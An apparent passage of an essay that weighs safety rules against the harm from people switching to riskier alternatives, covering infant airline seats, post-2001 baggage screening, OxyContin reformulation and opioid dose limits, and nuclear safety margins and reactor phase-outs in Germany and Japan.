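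The FAA has changed its mind more than once about requiring child seats on aircraft. It rejected a rule in 1995, then took the first formal step toward one in 1998. Reason's *Little Restraint* quotes Jane Garvey, then head of the agency, calling a requirement "the right thing to do" after mentioning the earlier worry about driving. In January 2004, the agency told the NTSB that it would run an education campaign instead, and in August 2005 it announced its final decision not to require the seats. Shackelford's *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft* (2005) quotes Garvey's successor, Marion Blakey, as saying that if extra tickets made families drive, "we're inadvertently putting too many families at risk".

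The NTSB made two arguments against this. In *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004), it wrote that the FAA had based its estimates of cost and switching on incomplete information, an empirical claim that the FAA's 2011 update tried to answer. The NTSB's acting chairman, Mark Rosenker, also argued that infants "deserve the same protection" as other passengers, in a press release reposted by the consumer site Baby Bargains. That argument is about fairness, so counting road deaths can't settle it.

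By then the FAA expected a rule to save at most one life every 10 to 15 years, because airline crashes had become so rare. It assumed that a third of families would switch to driving on trips under 500 miles, with the share falling to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, 14 percent would switch, and the extra driving would kill 72 people over ten years. On these figures, the break-even share is 0.2 percent of families.

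The FAA's update uses the wrong factor to allow for careful family drivers. It multiplies the road risk by 0.53 and attributes this number to Newman and colleagues, but in their paper 0.53 is the factor for rural interstates. Their factors for the driver's age and sobriety multiply to 0.42, which would reduce the 72 deaths to about 57.

The switching rates are also guesses. The FAA scaled them to the share of all trips that people make by car at each distance, but families who already fly have shown that they prefer not to drive. The number of lives saved is uncertain too, because it is based on three deaths. After 17 years without a preventable death, the zero-failure bound used for self-driving cars puts the rate of such deaths below 1.8 per decade with 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate, and with 57 road deaths instead of 72, the break-even share is about 0.4 percent, so the FAA's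 estimate of 14 percent could be thirty times too high without changing the conclusion.

### Where the rule stands

The federal regulation, *Seats, safety belts, and shoulder harnesses* (eCFR), still requires a separate seat only once a child turns two. In *Allow Carriers on Planes*, Kaufman (2026) calls the decision not to ban lap travel one of his favorite examples of thoughtful rulemaking.

The main flight attendants' union continues to campaign for "a seat for every soul". In 2023, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, listed infant restraints among 25 turbulence recommendations that were still open, according to Good Morning America. Newman and colleagues left injuries from turbulence out of their calculations, which is a real gap. They thought counting injuries would strengthen the case against a rule, because serious injuries are about 80 times as common as deaths in road travel but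 less common than deaths in air travel.

The dispute may have lasted so long because deaths on planes are more visible than road deaths caused by ticket prices. When an infant dies on a parent's lap, investigators can identify the child and the missing restraint, but nobody can tell which road deaths happened because the price of a ticket led a family to drive. Bishai (2003) drew a similar contrast, between air tragedies and "predictable car crashes", in an editorial on Newman and colleagues' study.

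### Why the calculation is unusually clear

Governments count deaths on airliners and highways every year, so *a*, *b* and *c* can come from records instead of guesses about how dangerous a product might be. The alternative is also obvious, because Americans make 95 percent of their trips under 500 miles in private vehicles, whereas a user refused by one chat model could turn to any of hundreds of others.

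Price also affects whether families fly or drive. A rule requiring child seats would raise airfare by 45 percent for the average family with an infant and double it for a parent traveling alone with a baby. Economists have studied for decades how air travelers respond to price. A chat model's refusal has no dollar price, so there is no comparable research to draw on.

The only missing figure is *s*, the share of families who would drive. Nobody can observe it while lap travel remains legal, but another safety precaution made flying measurably less attractive.

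### Baggage screening after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, US airports screened about 5 percent of checked bags. After the attacks, Congress required them to screen every bag by the end of 2002. At most airports, passengers had to take their luggage to a separate screening area after check-in. The larger machines wrongly flagged almost 30 percent of bags, and staff had to search flagged bags by hand.

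*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compares the change in passenger numbers at airports that had begun screening bags with the change at airports that had not, using a tenth of all domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003. This comparison was possible because airports began screening at different times. John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, for example, began in October 2002, and Atlanta began around the end of the year.

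| Passengers | Change with baggage screening |
|---|---|
| Starting a trip, all airports | −6% |
| Starting a trip, 50 busiest airports | −9% |
| Starting a trip under 500 miles, 50 busiest airports | −16% |
| Changing planes | No clear change |
| Starting the journey home | No clear change |

Passengers who change planes don't have their bags screened again, so they serve as a comparison group. If a new runway or a cut in service had caused the drop in passengers, their numbers should have fallen too. Airlines did not change their fares or the number of flights in response to baggage screening, so neither explains the drop. The drop was larger on short trips, which suggests that many people drove, although the ticket data don't show what people did instead of flying.

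A 6 percent fall in air travel is plausible for a fairly small delay. Blalock and colleagues put the full cost of a typical one-way trip at $330, including the traveler's time. If screening added half an hour, worth $12.50, the cost rose by 3.8 percent. Earlier research suggests that each 1 percent increase in price reduces air travel by at least 1.6 percent, so a 3.8 percent increase would reduce it by at least about 6 percent.

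### Fear of flying and other changes

After the attacks, many people were also afraid to fly, the economy was weak, and airlines told passengers to arrive up to two hours early. Comparing airports removes these effects as long as they were the same size everywhere. Federal employees also took over passenger screening during 2002, but Blalock and colleagues estimated the effect of that change separately and found little or none.

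It is harder to rule out that fear changed differently from city to city. All three major New York airports, Boston's Logan and Washington National were among the first to start screening, and residents of those cities may have recovered from the attacks more slowly than people elsewhere. Most passengers who change planes in New York live elsewhere, as do those flying home from there, so data on these groups would not show a drop confined to New Yorkers. For fear to explain the drop, however, it would still have had to rise, or fade more slowly, just as screening began.

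The timing is also imprecise. Of the 50 busiest airports, 33 had no announced starting date, and Blalock and colleagues assumed that these airports began screening on January 1, 2003. They could not tell how long the drop lasted, because their data were quarterly and all the airports started within a few months of each other.

A simulation supports the same conclusion. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time on the airline industry's market share after 9/11* modeled travelers' choices on selected routes. Airlines' simulated share of trips was 32 percent when inspections took about two hours and 49 percent when they took ten minutes. Travelers benefited barely more from ten-minute inspections than from twenty-minute ones.

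### How many extra road deaths?

Blalock and colleagues estimated that baggage screening led to about 129 extra road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. They calculated that travelers took 3.2 million fewer trips, with 2.7 boardings each, and multiplied the lost boardings by 15 road deaths per million, a rate from their separate study of road deaths after September 11.

The estimate is probably much too high for that quarter, because it applies the full fall in travel to every airport for all three months, although most of the 50 busiest did not start baggage screening until around the end of December. The figure of 15 deaths is also hard to believe. At the national average of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, reaching that figure would take 1,000 miles of extra driving for each lost boarding, even if every lost passenger drove alone. The typical flight in the data covered about 600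 miles, and many passengers must have stayed at home, taken a train or shared a car.

Blalock and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 19 extra deaths in a quarter if screening had been in force everywhere and half the lost passengers had driven alone for 300 miles per boarding. They call this number very rough. Their evidence that people stopped flying is much stronger.

Whether screening raised total deaths depends on how many bombings it prevented, which nobody knows. If a bomb on an airliner kills 200 people, screening would have to prevent two or three bombings a year to offset 129 road deaths a quarter, but only about two every five years to offset 19 a quarter. The main unknown for baggage screening is its benefit, whereas for child seats researchers know the benefit fairly well and have to guess how many people would switch to driving.

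The screening study still helps with the child-seat question. If a delay worth $12.50 kept about 6 percent of passengers from flying, a 45 percent increase in a family's airfare would probably deter more. Only some of those families would drive, but at 2011 crash rates, fewer than one family in 200 switching to driving would be enough to cancel the benefit. The FAA's argument about switching is stronger than the NTSB's.

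Both safeguards can also be provided without discouraging people from flying. By the end of 2003, seven airports had machines that screened bags out of sight after passengers checked them at the ticket counter, so travelers were not delayed. For infants, the FAA has studied letting parents reserve the next seat free if the flight is not full. Newman and colleagues report that the agency found this far better than mandating child seats. Planes were 83 percent full on average in 2011, so some infants would still have to ride on a parent's lap, but no family would have a new reason to drive.

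## Limits on prescription opioids

Unlike the child-seat rule, two restrictions on opioid painkillers took effect, and death certificates and insurance records show what followed. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin replaced the original pill with one harder to abuse. In 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to be wary of high doses, and some states, insurers and clinics set fixed limits.

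Only the dose limits are a loose bound. The new pill blocked little legitimate use, because it still relieved pain for patients who swallowed it whole. But its introduction provides unusually direct evidence that people left a restricted product for a deadlier one.

### From OxyContin to heroin

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, and releases it over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, and some people snorted or injected the powder. In August 2010, Purdue Pharma switched to shipping a pill that turned gummy when crushed. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

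The two trends could have had separate causes. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested this by comparing states. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. Their basic model is

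heroin deaths in state *s* in year *t* = αₛ + γₜ + δₜMₛ,

plus an error term. Here αₛ stands for lasting differences between states, γₜ for anything that affected the whole country that year, and Mₛ for the state's misuse rate from 2004 to 2009. The important number is δₜ, the change in heroin deaths since 2009 that goes with each percentage point of earlier misuse. It was close to zero in every year before the new pill and rose sharply afterwards.

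By 2013, each additional percentage point in a state's earlier misuse rate meant about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The difference in misuse between Rhode Island and Illinois would therefore account for about 2.2 deaths per 100,000, twice the national heroin death rate in 2010.

Alpert and colleagues also checked other explanations. Heroin prices changed similarly in states with more and less misuse. Leaving out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, made little difference to the results. If some broader opioid policy had been responsible, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted a rise in heroin deaths, but it did not.

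In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and picked the one that best fitted the data. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, the month the reformulated OxyContin replaced the original, and heroin deaths began rising sharply in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downward turn in that quarter.

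The comparison of states and the timing together make a strong case that the new pill caused much of the rise in heroin deaths, though the exact share is less certain. Heroin deaths per person doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that they would have risen by only 21 percent without the new pill, so they attribute up to 80 percent of the increase to it. But their estimate is for a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, and every actual state had some.

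### The effect on total deaths

Evans and colleagues found that, nationally, each prescription opioid death prevented by the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin was replaced by a heroin death. The result varied with access to heroin, which they measured by a state's heroin deaths before 2010. Growth in combined deaths from prescription opioids and heroin slowed after the reformulation in states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, but not in states with a lot of both.

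Alpert and colleagues also found no net change in overdose deaths over the first three years. Their estimates all point to a small increase, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small decrease.

A rough break-even share helps explain this result. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 percent of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. Suppose everyone who gives up the pills either stops using opioids, with no further risk, or moves to heroin. Then *a* is 0.15, *b* is 0 and *c* is 0.5, so total deaths rise if more than 30 percent move to heroin.

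The actual share of people who switched to heroin after giving up OxyContin is uncertain. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programs, which Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of that third had chosen heroin. Only 3 percent had stopped abusing drugs. By these figures, nearly two thirds of those who gave up OxyContin went to heroin, about twice the break-even share. But the survey overstates switching because it leaves out people who quit without treatment.

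A national household survey gives the opposite impression. Evans and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people who had recently misused painkillers said they had ever used heroin. But the survey covers misuse of all painkillers, including by people who took a few pills and never crushed one, and people often don't admit to using heroin. The people who moved to heroin were probably already at higher risk than the average painkiller user, which would raise the break-even share above 30 percent.

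### When the alternative became deadlier

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, began to spread through the illegal drug supply in 2013. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017. They estimate that the new pill raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, which is equivalent to about 38,000 deaths that year.

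States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 had larger increases in fentanyl deaths from 2013 on. They also had more cocaine deaths, but almost all of the additional deaths also involved a synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula think the new demand for illegal opioids encouraged dealers to use fentanyl as a cheap filler, and that it then got into other drugs. It may have killed some people who had never used OxyContin.

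The estimate for 2017 is much less certain than the finding that people switched to heroin. It again compares the country with a hypothetical one that had no OxyContin misuse, a level about two and a half standard deviations below the average state's. It also implies that overdose deaths would have fallen after 2010 without the new pill, and Powell and Pacula acknowledge that this may come from extrapolating too far. Over a longer period, more other things can also change in some states and not in others.

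Fentanyl might also have arrived without the new pill, because it is cheap and easy to smuggle. Even then, people who had already moved to heroin would have been exposed to it, while people still taking factory-made pills would not. In the formula, *c* rose after the users had switched, so a break-even share calculated in 2010 from heroin users' death rate at the time would have been too high.

### How a dose threshold became a limit

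The CDC's 2016 guideline mainly advised primary care doctors treating chronic pain. It expressed each opioid dose as the equivalent amount of morphine. It advised doctors to reassess the risks before raising a dose to 50 milligrams a day, and to avoid raising it to 90 or more unless they could carefully justify it. It also recommended tapering, or gradually reducing, a dose when its benefits no longer outweighed its harms.

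Some states and health systems then set strict limits with few exceptions, whatever the patient's own risk, according to *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022). A month after the guideline came out, Maine passed a law that capped most patients at 100 milligrams a day, with exceptions such as cancer pain. From 2019, Medicare's drug plans had pharmacists contact the prescriber when a patient's total reached 90 milligrams.

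The exception for justified doses was easily dropped in practice. An insurer's software can add up a patient's milligrams but can't determine whether the doctor had a good reason for prescribing them. Doctors may also cut a high dose for fear of being blamed for an overdose.

The 90-milligram figure was about raising a dose, but the limits also applied to patients who were already above it. Someone who has been taking 150 milligrams for ten years can comply only by reducing the dose, which has its own risks.

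For many such patients, the threshold was a very loose bound. Larochelle and colleagues studied people on stable long-term doses with no sign of misuse. Among those who took at least 200 milligrams a day and stayed on their dose, 1.25 percent had a recorded overdose, suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts within 11 months. A 90-milligram limit would have applied to all of them, though nearly 99 percent had no such event.

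### What happened when doses fell

Alicia Agnoli and colleagues published the best-known study of dose reductions in JAMA in August 2021. They used insurance and medical records of 113,618 patients who had averaged at least 50 milligrams a day for a year. As Psychiatric News (2021) explains, a patient counted as tapered if the average daily dose fell by at least 15 percent in any of six overlapping 60-day windows. The adjusted rates per 100 patients per year were:

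| Emergency or hospital visits for | After tapering | Without tapering |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose or withdrawal | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Mental health crisis | 7.6 | 3.3 |

The first row includes withdrawal, which a dose reduction can cause directly, as well as overdoses, though press reports often call them all overdoses. Larochelle and colleagues cite an overdose rate 1.3 times as high after tapering, compared with 1.7 times for overdose and withdrawal combined. Withdrawal, which is harmful but less likely to kill than overdose, probably explains much of the difference.

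The tapered patients were also at higher risk from the start, with higher doses and higher rates of earlier overdoses, drug use disorders, depression and anxiety. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) reports that Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for earlier overdoses, depression, anxiety and the starting dose, among other factors. But they could adjust only for what was in the records. If a doctor cuts a dose because a patient arrives confused or keeps losing pills, the records may show only a dose reduction followed by an overdose.

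A few such patients can produce a large difference. Suppose tapering has no effect, and most patients have 5.5 overdoses per 100 people a year. If doctors taper 1,000 patients, and 100 of them already have a hidden problem that raises their rate to 40, the tapered group will average 9.0, which is almost the figure Agnoli and colleagues found.

Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared outcomes for 19,377 patients before and after tapering. One to two years after the taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 1.57 times as high as before it, and the rate of mental health crises was 1.52 times as high. Comparing patients with themselves controls for lasting differences between them, but a worsening problem that led the doctor to taper could still have contributed to the increases.

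### A closer imitation of a trial

Larochelle and colleagues tried to imitate a randomized trial. They left out people with signs of opioid misuse, who need treatment for addiction and not just a lower dose. That left 415,123 periods of stable treatment among 199,836 patients.

Larochelle and colleagues also had to avoid a bias caused by timing. An overdose in the first month would otherwise count against the stable dose, even if the doctor was going to taper in the second. They therefore made three copies of each patient's record and assigned one each to a stable dose, a taper and an abrupt stop. They dropped a copy once the patient's real dose no longer matched it, and gave more weight to similar copies that remained. An overdose that happened while the patient's dose still matched all three copies counted against all three.

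The share of patients with an overdose or a suicidal event within 11 months was:

| Starting dose per day | Stable dose | Taper | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–89 mg | 0.69% | 0.62% | −0.07 |
| 90–199 mg | 1.02% | 1.23% | +0.21 |
| 200 mg or more | 1.25% | 1.64% | +0.39 |
| All | 0.96% | 1.10% | +0.15 |

Overall, tapering was associated with about one more event for every 670 patients. This increase is far smaller than earlier studies had suggested, and an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain it. The insurance data also leave out people who died without reaching a doctor or hospital.

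Even so, the result counts against the dose limits, which were meant to reduce harm. The slight benefit below 90 milligrams could easily be due to chance. Above 90, where a limit forces patients to cut down, tapering was associated with more harm, especially at the highest doses. If a limit doesn't reduce harm among the patients who comply with it, *a* − *b* is zero or negative, and the break-even share is zero. Any patient who turned to street drugs would add to the total harm, but none of these studies recorded how many did.

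### The 2022 guideline and later evidence

The CDC replaced its guideline in November 2022. It removed the 50 and 90 milligram thresholds from the recommendations, although it still discusses doses in the supporting text. It also warned against treating the recommendations as inflexible standards. For patients already on high doses, it told doctors to weigh the risks of continuing against those of tapering, and to avoid stopping opioids suddenly unless there was a life-threatening problem.

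The evidence that CDC (2022) reviews is mixed. Long-term use of high doses raises the risk of a fatal overdose, but several studies found that stopping opioids does too. In one study, patients who stayed off opioids for at least three months had about half the risk of overdose, while doses that went up and down raised the risk. In another, stopping was associated with fewer overdoses but more suicides. Tapering may therefore make patients safer if they complete it but put them in more danger if they start and fail.

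More studies of the same kind may not settle the question. *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms* (Dhillon, Gou and colleagues) found 15 observational studies with 826,726 participants. Fourteen used administrative data, which rarely include the doctor's reason for lowering the dose. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from not knowing those reasons.

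### Existing users and new ones

The risks of tapering may depend on how long someone has been taking a high dose. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (2025) followed adults who had recently begun long-term treatment at higher doses. Those whose doctors started to taper within three months had fewer overdoses over the next year. Among patients whose dose initially fell by 20 to 40 percent, the risk was 60 percent lower. This study is also observational, and doctors may have tapered the patients who were doing best. But the result fits the idea that a threshold can protect people who have not yet become dependent and harm those who have.

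People who were already addicted when the new OxyContin came out had a strong reason to look for a substitute, but people who had never crushed a pill had much less reason to start using heroin. A safeguard could therefore raise deaths at first and reduce them later.

As an invented example, suppose a new pill leads 10,000 existing users to switch to heroin, which raises their yearly risk of death from 0.15 to 0.5 percent. That adds 35 deaths a year. Suppose it also stops 5,000 people a year from starting to misuse pills. If nobody in either group quits, this prevents 7.5 deaths in the first year, 15 in the second and 37.5 in the fifth, which is the first year the pill prevents more deaths than it adds. But if fentanyl doubles the death rate among heroin users, the switch adds 85 deaths a year, and the pill doesn't prevent more than that until the twelfth year.

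Powell and Pacula looked for such a benefit and did not find one. If fewer people were becoming addicted, fewer should have been entering treatment for the first time. Instead, first-time admissions for heroin rose faster in states that had more OxyContin misuse before the new pill. But people can take years to seek treatment after they start using drugs, so a later benefit is still possible. It would have to be very large to make up for the deaths up to 2017 that Powell and Pacula attribute to the new pill.

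### Treatment as the alternative

The danger of losing access to pills depends on what else is available. The main medicines for opioid addiction are methadone and buprenorphine, which prevent withdrawal and reduce craving. Powell and Pacula cite research showing that overdose deaths fall when treatment becomes easier to get.

Treatment changes the break-even calculation by giving people who lose access to pills an alternative to heroin. If 40 percent of those who give up pills move to heroin and the rest stop, the death rates used earlier imply that the group's average risk rises from 0.15 to 0.20 percent a year. If half of those who would have moved to heroin enter treatment instead, and their risk there is 0.1 percent, the average falls to 0.12 percent and the same restriction saves lives.

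Treatment was hard to get when the restrictions took effect. Methadone for addiction was available only through specially licensed clinics, and until the end of 2022 doctors needed a federal waiver to prescribe buprenorphine. In the 2020 fiscal year, the federal government assigned $17 billion to reducing the supply of drugs and $15 billion to treatment, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Alpert and colleagues concluded that treating addiction may do more than restricting a single drug, because substitutes are easy to find.

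Patients who take opioids for pain and are not addicted need a doctor who will keep treating the pain. The CDC cites a study in which patients' care often ended after their doses were tapered. When a clinic enforces a dose limit by dismissing patients, they lose the doctor who could have noticed withdrawal, slowed the taper or found another treatment.

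## Nuclear power and stacked safety factors

Engineering limits often combine several cautious numbers, unlike an opioid threshold, which is only one, and their safety margins multiply. In nuclear power, this extra caution can make reactors more expensive to build and run, so that power companies burn more coal or gas instead. The best estimates of deaths from that switch are large, but they concern reactors that governments shut down, not reactors that strict rules made too expensive.

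### What a safety factor covers

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load engineers expect. If a crane hook will lift one ton and is designed with a safety factor of five, it should hold up to five tons.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, say the spare strength protects against heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, errors in the theory of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can measure variation in loads and materials by weighing trucks or breaking samples of steel, but they can rarely quantify the other three.

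They also seldom learn how much spare strength a structure has, since most structures never collapse, as *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out. Some of that strength doesn't appear in the stated safety factor, because building codes use simplified models that err on the safe side. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project description from the Technical University of Munich, calls this "hidden safety".

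### Fixed factors or probabilities

Probabilistic design sets a target for the chance of failure and works out the strength needed to meet it. Suppose beams carry an average load of 50 tons and have an average strength of 100 tons, a safety factor of two. If load and strength each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 tons, about 1 beam in 5,000 will fail. If the standard deviation of the strength is 20 tons instead, about 1 in 80 will fail. The risk is about 60 times higher, although the safety factor is still two.

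But suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the more uniform beams has only half its intended strength because of a mistake on site. The chance of failure rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,400, and nobody could have known in advance how often such mistakes happen. With a safety factor of four, a beam that lost half its strength would still hold 100 tons. The main argument for fixed factors is that they can protect against a danger even when nobody can assign it a probability.

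Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers need both probabilities and safety factors. Probabilities are useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, while safety factors are indispensable where a probability would be meaningless. Probabilities can also be less objective than they look. According to *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, two about equally justifiable codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

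The defense justifies having a margin, but not a margin of any particular size. Extra strength doesn't help much if a builder leaves out a crucial bolt. As European codes introduced separate "partial" factors for loads and materials, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that gross errors in design or construction were the greatest risk to the public, and that too much emphasis on the factors disguised that risk.

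### How cautious assumptions multiply

Suppose an assessor multiplies several uncertain quantities, such as how much of a substance escapes, how much of it reaches a person and how harmful each unit is. To be careful, the assessor uses the 95th percentile of each, the value it has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

Let the *k* quantities be independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve, and let each logarithm have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of each 95th percentile is μ + 1.645σ, so the logarithms of the cautious values add up to kμ + 1.645kσ. The logarithm of the true product has mean kμ, but its standard deviation is only σ√k, because high values of some quantities tend to coincide with low values of others. The cautious answer therefore lies

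1.645kσ/(σ√k) = 1.645√k

standard deviations above the middle. For three quantities that is 2.85, near the 99.8th percentile, and for five it is 3.68, near the 99.99th.

The percentile doesn't depend on σ, but the size of the overestimate does. If each 95th percentile is twice the median, the results are:

| Quantities multiplied | Cautious answer, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile | Chance that the truth exceeds the cautious answer |
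|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.3 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.7 | 1 in 8,500 |

With five quantities, an assessor who wanted 95 percent confidence would get a figure nearly seven times too high, even though each step seemed only moderately cautious.

The result assumes that the quantities are independent. If they always rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product. For three quantities whose logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives about the 98th percentile of the product.

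Assuming independence can also make a plant look much safer than it is. If three backup generators each fail 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at once. The plant's owner had prepared for a wave about 6 meters high, but this one was roughly 14. A nuclear plant can have far too much margin in some parts and far too little in another.

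### Is the radiation model a loose bound?

Radiation rules use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. By a common estimate, each rem (a unit of radiation dose) adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying from cancer. The US limit for members of the public is 100 millirem (0.1 rem) a year, so under this model a year at the limit adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance. People get 300 to 400 millirem a year from natural sources, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

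The model extends the risk seen at high doses, largely among atomic bomb survivors, in a straight line toward zero. The line is very hard to check directly at low doses. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, and a dose of one rem would raise this to 20.05 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need two groups of about 10 million people each, alike in everything but their dose. For a dose of 10 rem, about 100,000 people per group would be enough.

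Critics of the model argue that cells repair damage from small doses, so the true risk may be lower or zero. How much the model would then overstate the risk depends on the dose. Suppose the first 1 rem a year is harmless and any dose above that adds risk at the rate the model assumes. The model would overstate the risk of a 5-rem dose by a quarter, but it would also calculate a risk for a 100-millirem dose when the true risk is zero.

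*Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) points the other way. The study followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancer rose by about 52 percent per 100 rem, and the increase per rem was no smaller at low doses. With a baseline risk of 20 percent, that is very roughly 1 extra death per 1,000 people exposed to one rem, twice the common estimate. The uncertainty is wide, and smoking or asbestos could explain part of the effect, but the result makes it hard to call the model a loose bound. The model is better described as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, with most of the doubt at the lowest doses.

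### As low as reasonably achievable

Even when doses are below the legal limits, American rules require operators to keep them "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In theory, this means weighing costs against benefits. To help judge what is reasonable, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published a value of $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. One person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. If each rem carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of death, that comes to $10.4 million for each death prevented, close to what US agencies spend on other safety measures.

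Operators often spend much more. The NRC says the benchmarks companies set generally "significantly exceed" its own figure, and that the test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that people will reduce doses whenever they can. A plant that spends $50,000 per person-rem is paying about $100 million for each death prevented, even if the linear model is right. This extra spending comes from how people apply the risk estimate, so a better estimate would not necessarily remove it.

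Reducing a worker's radiation dose can also harm the worker directly. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a plant worker who wears full protective gear and a respirator in an area with airborne radioactive material. She thinks the heat stress could hurt the worker more than a low dose would (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

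Other rules stack cautious assumptions. The NRC's emissions standard is 10 millirem a year, a tenth of the public limit. It applies to a hypothetical person living at the plant's property line. Real neighbors live farther away, where air and water have diluted the emissions. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to a very similar assumption in the EPA's cancer assessments.

### What replaces nuclear power

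The harm from losing a reactor depends on what generates the electricity instead. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, for the research site Our World in Data, compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution. Nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity 100,000 Americans use in a year. A stricter rule could at best reduce this rate to zero, so in the break-even formula *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.

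| Replacement | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Break-even share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 0.1% |
| Gas | 2.8 | 1.1% |
| Wind | 0.04 | 75% |
| Solar | 0.02 | None, because solar is safer |

The coal figure comes from older European plants, and modern ones with better filters do less harm. The nuclear figure depends on disputed estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. Even if nuclear power were ten times as deadly as estimated, the break-even share against coal would be only 1.2 percent.

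### Germany's phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the others. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records from 2010 to 2017 to predict each plant's output under given conditions, such as demand and wind power supply. They then ran the model as if the closed reactors were still available, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity.

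Their 2019 working paper estimated that the added air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from these deaths. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths.

To prevent as many deaths as they cause, the closures would have to avert severe accidents at a rate that is implausible for German reactors. The World Health Organization projected in 2005 that Chernobyl could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people it exposed most. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have to prevent an accident of that size about every four years, or every 15 years if Chernobyl's true toll is 16,000. Some people would also count the land and homes that an accident could make unusable.

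The assumptions about what would otherwise have happened are more open to question. Jarvis and colleagues took the growth of wind and solar power as given. If the phase-out itself made Germany build more of them, the estimate overstates how much extra coal power it caused. Germany had planned since 2000 to retire its reactors and had extended their lives only in 2010, so compared with the older plan, the 2011 decision mainly brought closures forward. The EU also limits total carbon emissions from power plants, so lower emissions elsewhere may have offset some of the extra carbon dioxide in Germany.

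Estimates of deaths from air pollution usually assume a roughly linear effect too. An analyst who rejects the linear model for radiation but accepts it for soot is using two standards of evidence. The evidence for soot is stronger, because researchers have measured higher death rates at ordinary city concentrations, but the soot estimate also becomes less certain in clean air.

### Japan after Fukushima

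Japan's reactors also stopped after the accident, and utilities burned imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by different amounts depending on how much each region had relied on nuclear power, with increases of up to 38 percent in some places. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, and how much deadlier cold weather became as a result.

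In Japan's 21 largest cities, the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. These cities have 28 percent of the country's population, so the same rate everywhere would mean about 4,600 deaths nationwide. The study compares its figure for the cities with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. Later official counts of evacuation deaths exceed 2,000, which is more than the estimate for the cities but less than the nationwide figure.

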